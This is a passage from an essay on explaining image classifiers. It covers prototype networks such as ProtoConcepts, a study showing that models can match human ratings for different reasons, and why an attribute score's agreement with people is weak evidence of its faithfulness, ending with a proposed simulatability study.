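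Ma and colleagues wanted to make the pictures themselves clearer. Like Pach and colleagues, they object that attribute scores are ambiguous, here about which texture matters. In their network, ProtoConcepts, a prototype is a small region of latent space instead of a single point. All training patches inside the region count as equally good matches, so the display can show several and a person can look for what the patches have in common. People who saw these displays identified the network's answer 62.1% of the time.

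One ProtoPNet prototype for the male ruby-throated hummingbird seemed to represent its red throat. A ProtoConcepts prototype, shown as several patches, suggested something broader that included the grey head and the change of colour towards the breast. But patches from the same species tend to share colour, texture and shape, and the network may use only one of these. Patches and attribute scores could complement each other, since the patches show which red or which stripes are involved and the scores test whether they matter.

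### Models that match people for different reasons

A model may give the same answers as people without using the same attributes. *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) examines a version of this problem using AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for how authentic they looked. The researchers took six pretrained image networks, kept them fixed, and trained a small additional network on each to predict the average rating.

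Researchers trained ten versions of each of the six networks and made heat maps with Grad-CAM, LIME and a method that covers small squares of the image and records how the prediction changes. Barlow Twins and DenseNet161 predicted the human ratings almost equally well, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.63. Even a perfect model would reach only about 0.82 because the ratings are noisy.

The heat maps were fairly stable when the researchers retrained the same network. With Grad-CAM, the average correlation between maps was 0.99 for Barlow Twins and 0.78 for DenseNet161. Maps from different networks generally agreed only weakly. With the method that covers squares of the image, the correlation was close to zero for every pair except VGG16 and VGG19, two closely related networks, where it was 0.35.

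Some of the networks may still have used the same parts of the images, because maps that assign a value to every pixel are noisy and the researchers used only one version of each network for the comparison with covered squares. The six networks also differed in how well they predicted the ratings, from 0.50 to 0.63, so the argument about equal predictions applies best to Barlow Twins and DenseNet161. Even identical maps wouldn't show that two networks depend on the same attributes.

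Another part of the study is closer to attribute scoring. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality correlated at 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity fairly well by judging quality. After the researchers removed the part of the ratings and predictions that quality could account for, the remaining correlation was 0.24 for Barlow Twins but only 0.01 for VGG16, down from an original 0.54. VGG16 seems to have predicted the authenticity ratings almost entirely through quality.

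If a model gives the same answers as people, that is poor evidence that it gives them for the same reasons. For example, if yellow objects in a set of photographs are nearly always round, a model that uses colour and a person who uses shape will usually agree. The difference shows up only in photographs where colour and shape don't go together, or when one of them is deliberately changed.

### Should a score agree with people?

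Researchers often distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how reasonable it seems to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes the model. The argument against using human agreement to validate attribute scores is that a faithful score should differ from people's judgements wherever the model does. For example, a dermatologist would not cite a coloured patch beside a mole as a reason to call the mole harmless. If a network has learned to use the patch, a score that matches the dermatologist's judgement is wrong, and it hides the network's reliance on the patch from the hospital, which needs to know about it.

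A little arithmetic shows how misleading agreement can be. Let $m$ be the share of images in which the model's most important attribute is the one people name, and $a$ the share in which the score points to the attribute people name. The score must then be wrong about the model in at least

$$|a-m|$$

of the images. Suppose the model agrees with people in 70% of images. A perfect score also agrees with people in 70%, and a score that agrees in 95% must be wrong in at least 25%. A researcher who chose the score with the higher human agreement would have chosen the worse one.

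Equal shares don't prove that a score is right either. If both are 70%, the score could differ from people's answers in 30% of images and the model could differ from them in another 30%, so the score would be wrong about the model in 60% of images. In practice, nobody knows $m$ without an independent way to find out what the model uses, such as a dependence that researchers have planted. Researchers who have one can check the score against the model directly, without people's opinions.

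The opposing argument is that people want explanations they can use, for example to catch an error or decide when to rely on the model. Nauta and colleagues' method produces 10,000 local scores for each photograph, and a person can't use them all, even if every one is correct. For this reason, Kim, Meister and colleagues argue that researchers should test explanations on people. Davoodi and colleagues write that a model that fails their tests isn't a good interpretable model.

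This argument supports testing whether explanations are useful more than it supports requiring people to find the reasons sensible. A usefulness test can score people on how well they predict the model's answers, even when those answers are wrong. If a score shows that a network calls every brown bird a sparrow, people may think this is a terrible way to recognise sparrows and still predict the network's answers correctly. HIVE also found that participants often accepted explanations for wrong predictions, so making those explanations more convincing could make the errors harder to catch.

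Disagreement with people's judgments can still be a reason to check a score. When everyone finds a shape obvious, a high texture score may mean that the network uses texture, or that the blur damaged the contours. People's judgments can't show which explanation is correct.

A simulatability study could measure usefulness and plausibility separately by comparing three groups: one that sees the real scores, one that sees scores from a different photograph of the same class, and one that sees no scores. Both groups with scores would also rate how convincing they found them. If the real scores led to better predictions than the borrowed ones, people would be learning something about the individual image. If both led to equally good predictions, any advantage over the group without scores would come from general information about the class, or simply from having numbers to look at. If people found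 the borrowed scores just as convincing as the real ones, their ratings would not show whether a score is right.
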